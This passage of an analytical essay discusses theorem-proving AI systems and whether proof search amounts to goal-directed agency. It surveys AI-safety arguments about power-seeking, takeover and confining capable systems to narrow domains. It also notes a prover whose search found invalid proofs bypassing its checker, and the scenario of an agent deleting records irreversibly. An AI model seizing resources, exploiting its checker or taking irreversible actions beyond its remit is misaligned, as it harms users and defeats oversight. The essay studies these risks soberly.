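The last two rows suggest that most of the saving came from dividing the work and little from good decisions about when to quit. The single-conversation agent rereads its whole history at every turn, while LEVER gives each lemma its own shorter conversation. Jain and colleagues report that rejecting a plan on predicted cost rarely saved money, and that some redraws only added cost. They compared complete systems and did not run LEVER with redrawing switched off, so the value of the rule itself is uncertain.

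The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Jain and colleagues ranked the problems by how much the rival agent had spent on them in an earlier run, then left out the 50 most expensive and all the cheap ones. Choosing problems that were costly for the rival may exaggerate LEVER's lead. The researchers also calculated costs as if 90% of the text each model read qualified for the discount on recently read text. At the prices they actually paid, LEVER was 16% cheaper instead of 34%, and the rival solved 86.3% of the problems.

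LEVER can pursue other objectives by adding a penalty to the cost. In one test on 20 problems, it reduced references to results outside the theorem's subject by 42% compared with the rival's proofs. In an early version of this test, the estimated number of outside references for any unproved goal was zero. This was too optimistic about untried options and made starting again always look better than continuing, so LEVER kept abandoning its work and the graph grew huge. Jain and colleagues fixed this by assuming four references per goal.

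### What one more attempt is worth

Metareasoning is reasoning about what further computation is worth. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out its principles in 1991. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to proofs about software. Its system, CoCo-Prover, treats each proof attempt as having a cost and an uncertain result.

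Suppose that the best current plan will take J more units of computation. The prover could first try something quicker that costs k and finishes the proof with probability p. If it fails, the prover is back where it was and still has to pay J. The expected total is k + (1 − p) × J, so the attempt is worthwhile when

```
k ≤ p × J
```

In the running example, J is 9. A quick attempt that takes 2 units of effort and has a 30% chance of success is worth making, because 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, which is more than 2. With a 20% chance it isn't, because 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, which is less than 2. The rule assumes that the current plan will eventually succeed and that a failed attempt provides no useful information.

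CoCo-Prover uses a language model, the "router", to choose the next action and how much effort to allow, based on the open goals and the record of past attempts, without calculating p or J. The router can run an automatic tool that needs no language model, call one agent to write a proof or another to propose a lemma, or request a review of what went wrong. Running the router also costs money, so it is worth using only if it saves more than it costs. On a sample of 30 problems, replacing it with a fixed order of actions raised the total cost by 39.9% and left one more problem unsolved.

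The benefit was much larger on big tasks. CoCo-Prover solved up to 26 of 43 tasks drawn from whole software repositories, while general coding agents solved at most three. On smaller problems that both could solve, it saved between 1.3% and 30.9% over the strongest rival with two of the three language models tested, and more with the third.

### Detecting dead ends and going back

The clearest evidence that a line has failed is a proof that its goal is false, and AlphaProof and Aristotle can both look for one by working on the goal's negation. For each 2024 Olympiad problem that required an answer as well as a proof, a language model guessed 500 answers, and AlphaProof spent up to 10 minutes trying to disprove each guess. It eliminated 99% of the wrong guesses for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the sixth and hardest problem.

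CoCo-Prover's reviewer first looks for a counterexample by testing the goal on specific cases. If the goal seems true, the reviewer compares how much more effort it expects the current route and an alternative to take, and how likely each is to succeed. A language model makes this judgment, so it can be wrong.

CoCo-Prover also records which results depend on which lemmas, so it can backtrack without discarding proofs that still hold. For example, if it has proved lemma A and used an unproved lemma B to prove lemma C, and B turns out to be false, it discards B and the proof of C but keeps A. Yao and colleagues criticize earlier provers for throwing away a whole sketch when one of its lemmas fails. Their component tests didn't remove the reviewer, so the tests don't show how much it contributed.

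Backtracking helps only if the prover doesn't repeat its mistake. CoCo-Prover's agents share a record of error messages and counterexamples. When LEVER redraws a goal, the model is told which earlier lemmas it proved and which it reported as false, with reasons. Aristotle marks each lemma in a failed attempt as proved or unproved and asks the model for a new list of lemmas. *Aristotle* notes that an attempt may fail because the strategy was wrong, or because it was right but the lemmas were too large, so the system asks the model to consider both possibilities.

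Abandoning a line can also waste what the prover learned there. Leo Yao's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), tested this on 423 program-verification tasks. The baseline was GPT-5.4 working in one uninterrupted conversation of up to 50 turns. Yao suspected that such an agent tends to stick to its first strategy, and designed search systems in which a parent agent could send helpers in new directions, undo steps and resume earlier work. All had the same limit on language-model calls.

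The uninterrupted agent solved the most tasks, 95.0%. The first search system started each helper without the earlier helpers' working history and solved 67.8%. A later version that kept this history solved 88.2%. In that version, helpers that resumed an earlier conversation finished the proof 48.6% of the time, compared with 18.0% for those sent in a new direction. Part of this gap is probably due to the parent choosing to resume the most promising attempts, but new helpers also spent much more of their time searching the library for lemmas.

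These results seem to conflict with LEVER's advantage over a single conversation, but the tasks and models were different, and LEVER gives each lemma's conversation a copy or summary of its parent's. Together, the studies suggest that dividing the work helps when the prover keeps what it has learned, and that a strong general model can change direction without a separate search program.

### Free undo and irreversible action

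AlphaProof keeps one search tree throughout a proof attempt, can return to any saved proof state, and settles on a sequence of tactics only when the proof is complete. AlphaZero, by contrast, has to make a chess move after each search and can't take it back. Hubert and colleagues explain that AlphaProof can search this way because proving resembles "a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment".

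By contrast, an AI agent moving a company's customer records to a new system may be unable to restore the old records if it deletes them and the new copies turn out to be damaged. If it emails the wrong customers, it can apologize but can't unsend the message. It can try to predict how customers will react, but no simulator will give it the exact answer. Months later, it may still not know whether the move succeeded, because sales could have fallen for other reasons.

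A prover faces none of these problems. It can undo any step and lose only the computation already done. Apart from the software faults described earlier, Lean reliably returns the result of each tactic, and the kernel reliably recognizes a finished proof. The main uncertainty is whether a goal is provable and how much work it will take.

The rule for buying an attempt shows what changes outside the proof. Let D be the extra cost that a failed attempt causes, such as repairing damaged records. The attempt is now worthwhile only when

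```
k + (1 − p) × D ≤ p × J
```

For a prover, D is zero, because nothing it tries in Lean can do any damage. With the earlier numbers (k = 2, p = 0.3, J = 9), the attempt is worthwhile only if D is at most 1. If failure would cause 5 units of damage, the left side is 5.5 and the right side is still 2.7. A system trained only on proofs therefore gets no practice at estimating D.

Learning by trial is therefore the part of the skill that relies most on being able to undo steps easily. AlphaProof's exploration bonus favors tactics the search has rarely tried, even if they look poor. This is sensible when a bad tactic wastes only a moment of computation, but it would be reckless if a bad action could delete a database. AlphaProof's training also depends on reliably checking each of millions of attempts. If the checker were unreliable, the same methods would tend to find and repeat whatever it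 wrongly accepted.

Other parts of the skill don't need any of these features, such as the ability to undo a step or simulate it perfectly. A builder or a project manager should also ignore money already spent, compare the remaining costs of the options, begin with the part most likely to fail, and keep track of which work depends on a doubtful assumption. Doing this requires estimates of cost and of the chance of success, which come from experience of the subject. LEVER's cost predictions, for instance, draw on 40 examples of proof goals, which wouldn't help anyone estimate the cost of a bridge. The rule for when to stop is easier to reuse than the estimates it uses, and experiments covered later take a stopping rule learned on mathematics and test it on other agent tasks.

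Software development lies between the two cases. Before release, a coding agent's position is much like a prover's, because it can save every version of a program, undo its changes and run tests in an isolated copy. But tests are less reliable than a kernel, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. After release, the program can lose customers' data or send their money to the wrong account, and restoring the previous version won't reverse that.

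## Whether searching for proofs amounts to having goals

In Lean, a goal is a statement that still needs a proof. People who worry about an AI's goals usually mean something more like a person's wish to keep a job or help a friend. "Goal" can also mean the reward that engineers choose for training. The table separates these meanings for NanoProof, the small specialized prover described earlier.

| Sense of "goal" | In NanoProof | How long it lasts |
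|---|---|---|
| Search target | The theorem that a user enters | Until the search ends |
| Training reward | −d, where d is the depth of the finished proof | Until training ends |
| Lasting preference about the world | Nothing in its design requires one | Across all tasks |

A system can have a search target without having a preference. A user could give NanoProof a statement and then its negation, and it would run the same procedure on both. A mathematician who hoped the statement was true might put less effort into refuting it.

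The reward doesn't imply a preference about the world either. The trained network favors tactics that lead to shorter proofs, but only for the theorem it is working on. It could do this equally well without preferring a world with more short proofs, or one in which its computer stays on.

This doesn't rule out a lasting preference, because training on outputs keeps whatever internal tendencies produce good outputs. But NanoProof's outputs affect only the proof, so a preference about anything else would earn no extra reward. A general model is a harder case because it has learned from human writing and many other kinds of training, and it may have acquired lasting tendencies before anyone asked it for a proof.

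### Three definitions of optimization

Writers on AI safety have tried to define optimization without mentioning wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of all possible outcomes from best to worst:

```
power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)
```

In the earlier example, a proof has 20 steps with 30 possible tactics at each. If only one of the 30²⁰ sequences works, finding it takes about 98 bits of optimization. If a million work, it takes about 78. The measure can also be used to separate the network's contribution from the search's. If only one sequence works and the network's six suggestions at each step always include the right tactic, narrowing 30 options to six at every step accounts for 46 of the 98 bits, and searching through the suggestions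 accounts for the other 52.

A strong prover is a powerful optimizer by this measure, but whoever does the measuring supplies the ranking, which for a prover places proofs of the theorem above everything else. Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to call something an optimizer when people can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there. This is true of a strong prover, whose designers may expect it to prove a theorem without knowing which tactics it will use. Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for efficient optimization across many domains, so 98 bits in Lean wouldn't qualify. A commenter objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts, so blind trial and careful planning get the same score if they find the same proof.

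Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, divides optimization into two kinds in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try any candidate, see how good it is and then try another, and only its final choice matters. A control process steers a single course of events. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can correct its path but can't fly the route again. A chess program is a controller with selection inside it, because it examines many moves before making one that it can't take back.

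A prover is mainly a selection process, since it can return to any earlier proof state and its failed attempts don't make the finished proof worse. But Demski points out that an efficient search must also choose what to examine next. This is a form of control, because the search can't recover the processing time it spends on each candidate. LEVER makes this kind of choice when it either continues with a plan or spends computation on a new one. The only course of events a prover steers is therefore its own use of computation.

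According to Demski, the best known way to build a powerful controller is to combine a search with a model of the environment. The search picks the action that looks best in the model, and the real environment determines how well that action works. If a prover runs every tactic in Lean, the model and the environment can't differ, because Lean is the environment. The prover's search could become part of an agent that acts in the world, but somebody would have to supply a model of the world, and the search would never have been used with a model that is sometimes wrong.

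Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of end points, even when disturbed along the way. The definition applies to a whole physical system, including the thing that changes. One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer.

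A computer running a tree-search prover fits this definition too. If someone deleted half the search tree, the program would have to repeat some work but would still move toward a proof, if one was within reach. But it can't recover from many other disturbances. Flint contrasts a vase-moving robot, which small changes to its own parts can disable, with a living tree, which keeps growing after it loses branches. A prover is like the robot, because corrupting its network would stop it from finding proofs, and it can do nothing about a power cut.

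Flint also asks whether a system is retargetable, meaning that a tiny change could give it a different target. Editing one line, the theorem, is enough to redirect a prover, whereas no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll somewhere else. None of this makes the prover an agent, because a system can meet Flint's definition of an optimizing system without having a lasting preference. Flint counts a tree, for example, as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent.

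### Steering without wanting

A system without wants could still be dangerous. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump. The device isn't sentient, but it contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets the device to maximize the mother's distance from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. This achieves the specified outcome, which left out almost everything the user cared about.

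Like the Outcome Pump, a prover returns whatever meets the description it was given, even if the user stated the wrong theorem. But Lean's rules define exactly what counts as a proof, whereas Yudkowsky argues that no short description can cover everything people value. The Outcome Pump also selects from all physically possible futures, while a prover that can only write tactics selects from sequences of tactics. The worst sequence only wastes computation, unless somebody relies on a proof of the wrong statement.

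### Pointing the same search at another objective

Like the Outcome Pump, a general-purpose search in software accepts any objective. It takes a description of a problem and looks for a plan that solves it. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) asks why we might expect trained AI systems to contain one. Wentworth thinks people have one, and gives the example of a colleague whose tasks included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbors' complaints about a party, and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

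Wentworth had already based a safety proposal on this idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Researchers would locate the search process inside a trained AI, along with the AI's internal concept of something they wanted it to pursue, such as the user's intentions. They would then make that concept the search's objective. The search could still set its own subgoals, because only the outermost objective would change.

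Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected in the comments that search is too slow without shortcuts, and that the shortcuts may depend on the objective. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare a million, but then most of the skill lies in generating the right million, and changing the objective used for the final choice wouldn't change which plans it generates. Another commenter argued that if the chess program Stockfish were given the objective of having as many pawns as possible, its search would still run, but its tables of solved endgames and its methods for judging winning positions would be useless.

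Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment, not the objective. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a useful estimate of the route length between any two points. A further reply accepted that specialized systems would rely on narrower shortcuts, but argued that most of the danger would come from general ones.

Provers offer a limited test of this disagreement. All of them can switch to a new theorem, so cases in which a user changes what counts as a good proof are more informative. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a language model trained to shorten finished Lean proofs. The researchers kept the model and the procedure for using it but changed the objective from length to "heartbeats", a measure of how much work Lean does to check a proof. The table shows the results for 194 proofs.

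| Objective | Over 10% faster to check | Over 50% faster to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter proofs | 114 | 56 |
| Fewer heartbeats | 138 | 81 |

The change worked without a new model, though the proofs became slightly longer. But it was a small change, because shorter proofs also tend to be faster to check, so the model's training on length was useful for both objectives, unlike Stockfish's endgame tables in the pawn example.

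*ImProver 2* (2026) separates the objective from the model more explicitly. A language model generates several versions of a proof, and a program picks the correct version with the best score, which can come from any computable function. This separation is harder in LEVER because it needs a prediction for each unfinished goal as well as a score for the finished proof. Jain and colleagues had to supply a different way of predicting each quantity. When they asked for shorter proofs, they set the length predictions too low so that the search would explore more alternatives.

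These results support both sides of the argument about retargeting. The rule that picks the best candidate is easy to change. The estimates that guide the search are less portable, as Shah expected, although people can replace them without rebuilding the system.

All of these objectives concern a proof or the resources used to produce it. A system's success at them doesn't show that it could pursue a company's profits, which would require estimates that Lean doesn't provide.

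The search program's objective is easy to change, which is some evidence that the program has no lasting preference. This is less reassuring about how people might use the program, because a search with no objective of its own will work on whatever objective someone gives it.

### Whether the danger is in the search or the searcher

Wentworth has also argued that hard problems are dangerous whether or not the system that solves them wants anything. The argument appears in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), the blogger Raemon's retelling of a conversation prompted by a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Wentworth considers a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, before any AI has chosen or carried one out. Wentworth expects most of the promising plans to involve acquiring resources, because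 resources help with almost any large project. Most ways of acquiring resources would also harm people, because a plan has to meet many more conditions to respect everything people value.

An AI that only printed plans would therefore tend to print dangerous ones. People could inspect the plans, but they might not recognize the dangerous ones and might have to read a huge number before finding a good one. Wentworth thinks the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", and that people are wrong to look for it in the AI that makes the decisions.

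Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without acquiring resources outside the game. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. If so, difficulty alone doesn't make a search dangerous, and Wentworth would have to explain how curing cancer differs.

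Other commenters suggested that the difference is isolation from the real world. A chess program considers only chess moves, and people can check in advance that no legal move will cause a catastrophe. The same is true of the tactics used in proof search. A list of all possible proofs of a theorem, ranked by length, contains no plan for acquiring computers or money, however hard it is to find the shortest proof.

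This reply depends on which actions the system can consider, rather than on its task. One commenter pointed out that a powerful enough AI whose only objective was to beat a grandmaster might drug the opponent or take over more computers. Ngo agreed that such an AI would be dangerous but was asking whether a safer one could do the same job. Similarly, a general AI agent trying to prove a theorem could consider stealing computing time, while a program that can only propose tactics could not.

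Claude, a general model from Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with guidance from the mathematician Levent Alpöge, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. No one has reported that Claude tried to seize resources. This is some evidence for Ngo's guess that such a task doesn't require a dangerous agent, but it doesn't test the closed-domain argument, because Claude can do much more than propose tactics.

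Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave another reason to expect trouble outside closed domains. The world is too unpredictable for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. A plan for a series of experiments would need a branch for every possible result, including results that would force scientists to rethink their theories. A practical plan would instead be to run a reasoner that decides what to do as the results come in. People would then have to make sure that the reasoner was safe, even if the AI that proposed the plan was harmless.

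Soares applied this point to chess as well, because a program can't list all its moves before seeing the opponent's. The point doesn't apply to a finished formal proof. The search for the proof may need a flexible reasoner, but using the proof doesn't, because there are no opponent's moves or surprising experimental results to respond to. The prover can write out every step, and the kernel can check them all without running the prover again.

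### Keeping a capable system inside a narrow domain

A narrow domain protects people only if the system can do its job without leaving that domain. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) give reasons to doubt that an AI capable of large-scale original science could do this. They describe such an AI as approximately consequentialist, meaning it acts as if choosing actions to bring about a particular outcome. The term describes behavior, and the AI could also follow constraints. In chess, for example, checkmate is the outcome and the legal moves are the constraint.

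They define a consequentialist goal using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

```
MI(early actions; success | later state) ≤ ε
```

Here ε is a number close to zero. The formula means that if an observer knows the later state, learning the earlier actions tells them almost nothing more about whether the system succeeded. A prover's search target meets this condition, because the finished proof shows whether the search succeeded, no matter how many dead ends came before it. But the relevant state is only a proof, and the worry is about systems whose outcomes are in the wider world.

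Barnett and Gillen expect science to push a system into that wider world because its obstacles are new and varied. An engineer designing a fusion rocket might find that the steel is poor and have to negotiate with the producer or switch to another. Nobody could prepare a response to every such problem, so the AI would have to keep the outcome in mind and work out new ways to reach it. It would also need to learn new facts and skills, and having people direct all of that learning would slow it down greatly. Simple restrictions might not be enough to control such a system. For instance, an AI forbidden to make false statements could still mislead people with true ones.

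Barnett and Gillen list the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Apollo program and the Human Genome Project as examples of large scientific projects. But their argument seems weakest for mathematics. A prover never has to negotiate with a steel producer, and if it needs a new concept, it can define one in Lean. AlphaProof can also improve by practicing on variants of a problem. Barnett and Gillen note that an AI mathematician would have to explain complicated results to people, which would require some understanding of its readers. A formal proof reduces that need, because Lean's kernel can check it even if no person understands it.

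The argument is stronger for the provers that people now use on the hardest problems, because many of these provers rely on general models. The language model in LEVER can run Python programs and read and write files as well as use Lean. Such a model already contains knowledge about much besides mathematics, so whether the system stays within mathematics depends on its training and on what its operators allow it to do.

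Even a specialized prover can leave its intended domain by accident. NanoProof's search, for example, found invalid proofs that bypassed the kernel. The damage was small because NanoProof could only propose tactics.

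## The argument that proving skill carries over to real-world goals

Wentworth's argument was prompted by a debate between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky in an online chat in September 2021. They wanted to find out why they disagreed about the danger from advanced AI, and Ngo began with theorem proving because it was a clearer case than science in general. Yudkowsky later asked people not to summarize the conversation by naming his main idea, because what he argues depends on what the other person doubts. On mathematics, he gave reasons to worry but also made several concessions.

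### What Ngo asked and what Yudkowsky replied

Yudkowsky started from the claim that once one group can build a dangerously powerful AI, others will be able to within three months to two years. The first group would therefore have to use its AI to stop the rest. Ngo hoped that an AI could help by solving intellectual problems, which seemed safer than acting in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every AI output affects the world, and that a powerful system thinking about certain subjects could easily find dangerous strategies. Ngo answered that systems trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of what people use to pursue goals. They might understand the world better than people do and still be less inclined to act on it.

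Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky's theory ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics "without killing us all". Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little. He said that if proving theorems could save the world, with no need to explain them to people, that would immediately become the most important line of research. But he wouldn't know how to build such a prover safely.

Ngo described one way to train a theorem prover, in which one system sets problems and another solves them. Ngo expected the result to prove theorems far better than any person could, yet have no goals about the real world. As evidence, Ngo pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but was not much of an agent.

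Yudkowsky replied that this estimate had a predictable bias. People prove theorems by reusing the reasoning that their ancestors applied to stone hand axes and to each other. Anyone who doesn't know how this reuse works will imagine the abilities as more separate than they are, and so will find it less plausible that skill at proving theorems would generalize to making hand axes and manipulating people. He thought GPT-3 was a poor guide because it relied on a huge number of memorized, shallow patterns.

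Ngo said that neural networks don't have to learn the way people's ancestors did. Yudkowsky agreed with much of this, then made his first large concession. Suppose aliens would save the world in exchange for a formal proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers a and b and their sum. Yudkowsky thought people might plausibly get the proof by building a "shallow mind", which would memorize many patterns through self-play and search very deeply, but never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his theory ruled it out.

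Ngo had a stronger AI in mind, one that understands mathematics more deeply than people but perhaps understands nothing else. Yudkowsky conceded only that an AI trained solely on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were about as intelligent as a "village idiot". He was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

Ngo argued that evolution did very little to optimize human brains for science and a lot to optimize them for gaining power. He concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but replied that Ngo would overestimate the difference until he knew what the two abilities have in common. When Ngo suggested discussing that, Yudkowsky said he'd had little success explaining it to anyone.

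Ngo answered that ignorance also causes the opposite bias, since people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, noting that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any conscious being can both see and hear. This weakens his earlier point, because if ignorance can push the estimate either way, we can't tell which way to correct it just from knowing that people are ignorant.

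Ngo then suggested that mathematics is closer to pattern recognition than running a company is, because a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and consistency over long periods. Yudkowsky replied that "human math is very much about goals", since people prove smaller theorems in order to prove larger ones. He also conceded that an AI mathematician might work more like GPT-3 on the inside, with a program like AlphaZero's around it to direct the search. That outer program might be powerful enough without being reflective, meaning without reasoning about itself. So a superhuman formal prover that wasn't an agent could be much easier to build than other powerful systems. AlphaProof, described earlier, has roughly this design.

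Yudkowsky expected the successors of existing AI systems to generalize to taking over the world if they became sufficiently superhuman at almost anything. He conceded that with theorem proving this would plausibly happen more slowly and at a higher level of skill, especially if the network only recognized patterns and a separate program did the searching. But he warned that this design was not a general formula for safety, and that the skills companies could profit from seemed more dangerous.

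Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed why science might be riskier than proving theorems. A machine can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Scientists also form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. Ngo thought modeling the real world was a matter of degree, since some physics equations are barely separable from mathematics. Yudkowsky granted that an AI that only analyzed data it had not helped produce would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science".

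### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared this to a system that drives red cars. Developers can't make it very good at driving red cars without bringing it close to driving blue ones, because the paint makes no difference to steering or braking. They might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. When Ngo returned to the subject, Yudkowsky explained that he was concerned with how little would have to change for the system to drive a blue car, even if it had never driven one. The analogy is about ability, so it could still apply to a prover with no lasting preferences.

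In a second conversation three days later, Ngo asked why training would produce such general abilities instead of narrower ones that score equally well. Yudkowsky replied that a hard problem contains many subproblems, that learning a few overlapping methods that solve them all is easier than learning a separate solution to each, and that training will often find those methods first. For example, a prover that faces ten thousand kinds of goals could learn a trick for each kind, or it could learn to work backward from the conclusion, test special cases and look for a stronger statement to prove by induction. These general methods take less learning and also help with kinds of goals the prover has never seen.

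This is a good reason to expect a prover's skill to generalize across mathematics, but a weaker reason to expect it to generalize beyond it, because the methods only have to cover the subproblems that occur in training. For a specialized prover, those subproblems are all in Lean, where it can undo any step, so a method that works on all of them may still fail where mistakes are permanent.

The car analogy also assumes the point in dispute. Red and blue cars differ only in color, which obviously doesn't affect driving, whereas Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the differences between proving theorems and manipulating people matter. A car and a sailing boat might be a fairer comparison. An experienced driver already knows how to plan a route and allow for delays, so they would probably learn to sail faster than someone who had never traveled anywhere. But driving doesn't teach anyone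 to handle a vehicle that drifts with the current and has no brakes.

Yudkowsky suggested recognizing shallow learning by giving the system an example slightly outside its training data and watching it fail. A shallow system might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 meters by 18 meters. He admitted that he would have liked to use these as an example of two separate abilities, but Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown that they were close together. This supports his view that abilities are closer together than they look, but going from a calculation to a word problem about it is a much smaller step than going from proving theorems to managing people.

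### What human mathematicians can and can't show

Yudkowsky's main evidence for shared machinery is human history. In Ngo's summary of his position, if brains that evolved for hunting can quickly learn mathematics, then AIs trained on mathematics might quickly learn other skills. Yudkowsky commented that intellectual problems aren't special in this respect. He wrote that making hand axes would also be closely connected to taking over the world for anyone who learned to make them in a very general way.

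A reader of the published conversation objected that nobody could have observed anything else. Evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so it gave them no part of the brain just for that. Any species in this position that proves theorems must do it with abilities that evolved for other purposes, even if a machine could prove theorems without those abilities.

We can state the objection precisely using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Let G be the claim that any strong prover must have general abilities.

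```
odds of G after = odds of G before × P(evidence if G is true) / P(evidence if G is false)
```

The evidence for G is that human mathematicians reuse other abilities. This is certain if G is true and almost certain if G is false, because humans did not evolve separate abilities for proving theorems. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore close to 1, so the evidence barely changes the odds of G. The objector still allowed some update, since humans show that at least one possible kind of theorem prover can also reason about people.

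The human example also differs from the case of provers because people had general abilities before they applied them to mathematics. Yudkowsky's argument requires that a system which starts with mathematics will acquire general abilities. Even if a general method works for mathematics, a method learned from mathematics may be too narrow to work for anything else.

Ngo's own objection was that developers can train a machine without the conditions under which people evolved. A prover trains on theorems, while human ancestors had to survive among rivals. The two men also agreed that a "genomic bottleneck" pushed evolution toward brains that can cope with new tasks, because genes carry so little information that every child has to relearn what its parents knew. Engineers can copy a neural network's knowledge directly into its successor, so training doesn't create the same pressure.

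Another reader doubted that the bottleneck matters. Most of the human genome appears to do nothing, which suggests that evolution had room for more information if more would have helped. This reader also argued that training a very large network favors compact solutions anyway, because a solution that fixes fewer of the network's settings can be reached in more ways. If so, networks may be under a pressure toward general methods similar to the one Ngo thought they escaped. Someone replied that unused DNA is little burden to keep, but evolution has to keep removing harmful mutations from useful DNA, so the amount of useful information could still be limited.

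Withholding experience from an AI limits an ability without setting an exact boundary. Ngo imagined training an AI on scientific experiments that last hours or days. If it then ran for a month, it might forget what it was doing, because it had never needed a long memory. Yudkowsky considered a limited attention span a sensible precaution, though he didn't think such precautions would make the problem safe. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase but would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

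Ngo's objection is strong for a small specialized prover such as NanoProof but much weaker for general models. Customers pay for the skills that Ngo hoped a mathematical AI would lack, so developers teach them to general models by training on long tasks with computers.

### "A hair's breadth away"

In the same year, Nate Soares went further than Yudkowsky and described "good" theorem proving as "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the risk of catastrophe is far above the 5% minimum given in a report by Joe Carlsmith of the funder Open Philanthropy. Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%, partly because AI had already passed most of the tests that skeptics used to name. Theorem proving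 was among the few left.

Soares noticed that the claim depended heavily on the word "good", and took this as a sign that people could name only intangible barriers to AGI. The vagueness of the word also makes the claim hard to test. AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 Olympiad, which would have seemed very good in 2021, but it can't do tasks outside mathematics, such as writing a letter. Either this is evidence against Soares's claim, or Olympiad problems are too easy to test it. Settling this would require building a specialized prover that could do research mathematics at the highest level, then seeing how much work it took to make it general.

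### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a hard problem. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and it concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Knowing where these zeros are helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The hypothesis also had a special place in writing about AI risk, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines an AI that is told to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it.

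Claude first failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026, Anthropic described an attempt in which humans mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going". According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself vet them. The attempt produced a new result about the zeta function's zeros as a by-product, but the number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis.

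Anthropic's record of an earlier session on the hypothesis shows how Claude organized such a search. One person talked to one copy of Claude, the coordinator, for 54 hours spread over three days. The coordinator did almost no mathematics. It launched other copies, each with a written brief that contained:

- what the copy should try to prove, and which mathematical objects it should work with
- previous reports that it should start by reading
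- in most cases, a prediction of how the attempt would turn out
- a request to test the argument on a control case, where the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false

The control case catches a common kind of error. Some functions resemble the zeta function but have zeros in the wrong places. If an argument for the Riemann hypothesis also works for one of those functions, it must contain a mistake.

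Previous sections found that programs such as LEVER and CoCo-Prover can plan by choosing targets, forecasting results and passing on earlier findings. Here Claude, a general model, used the same skills to write instructions for other agents in ordinary language, with no kernel to check whether the instructions were well chosen. This is closer to managing a research team than to picking tactics. It shows that a system can have strong planning skills for mathematics that aren't tied to Lean's rules, but we can't tell from the record whether Claude got them from training on mathematics, from programming or from reading about how people organize work.

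The successful attempt had much more human direction. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had prepared for the problem since student days. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Alpöge describes steering the work toward combining two ideas that had appeared together in a simplified setting, and then finding the right place to apply them to the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline runs from October 6, 2026, when OpenAI announced a related technique, to November 16, a little under six weeks.

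The proof estimates a sum over the primes and their powers up to some number X, using a chain of constructions called theta lifts. One of Claude's suggestions was to use a chain of length √X, so a sum up to one million would need a thousand links. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge admitted to having little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof relies on, and released the proof as Lean code before fully understanding the surrounding theory.

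The code fills 175,187 files. A version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, followed five days after the announcement. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions passed independent checks.

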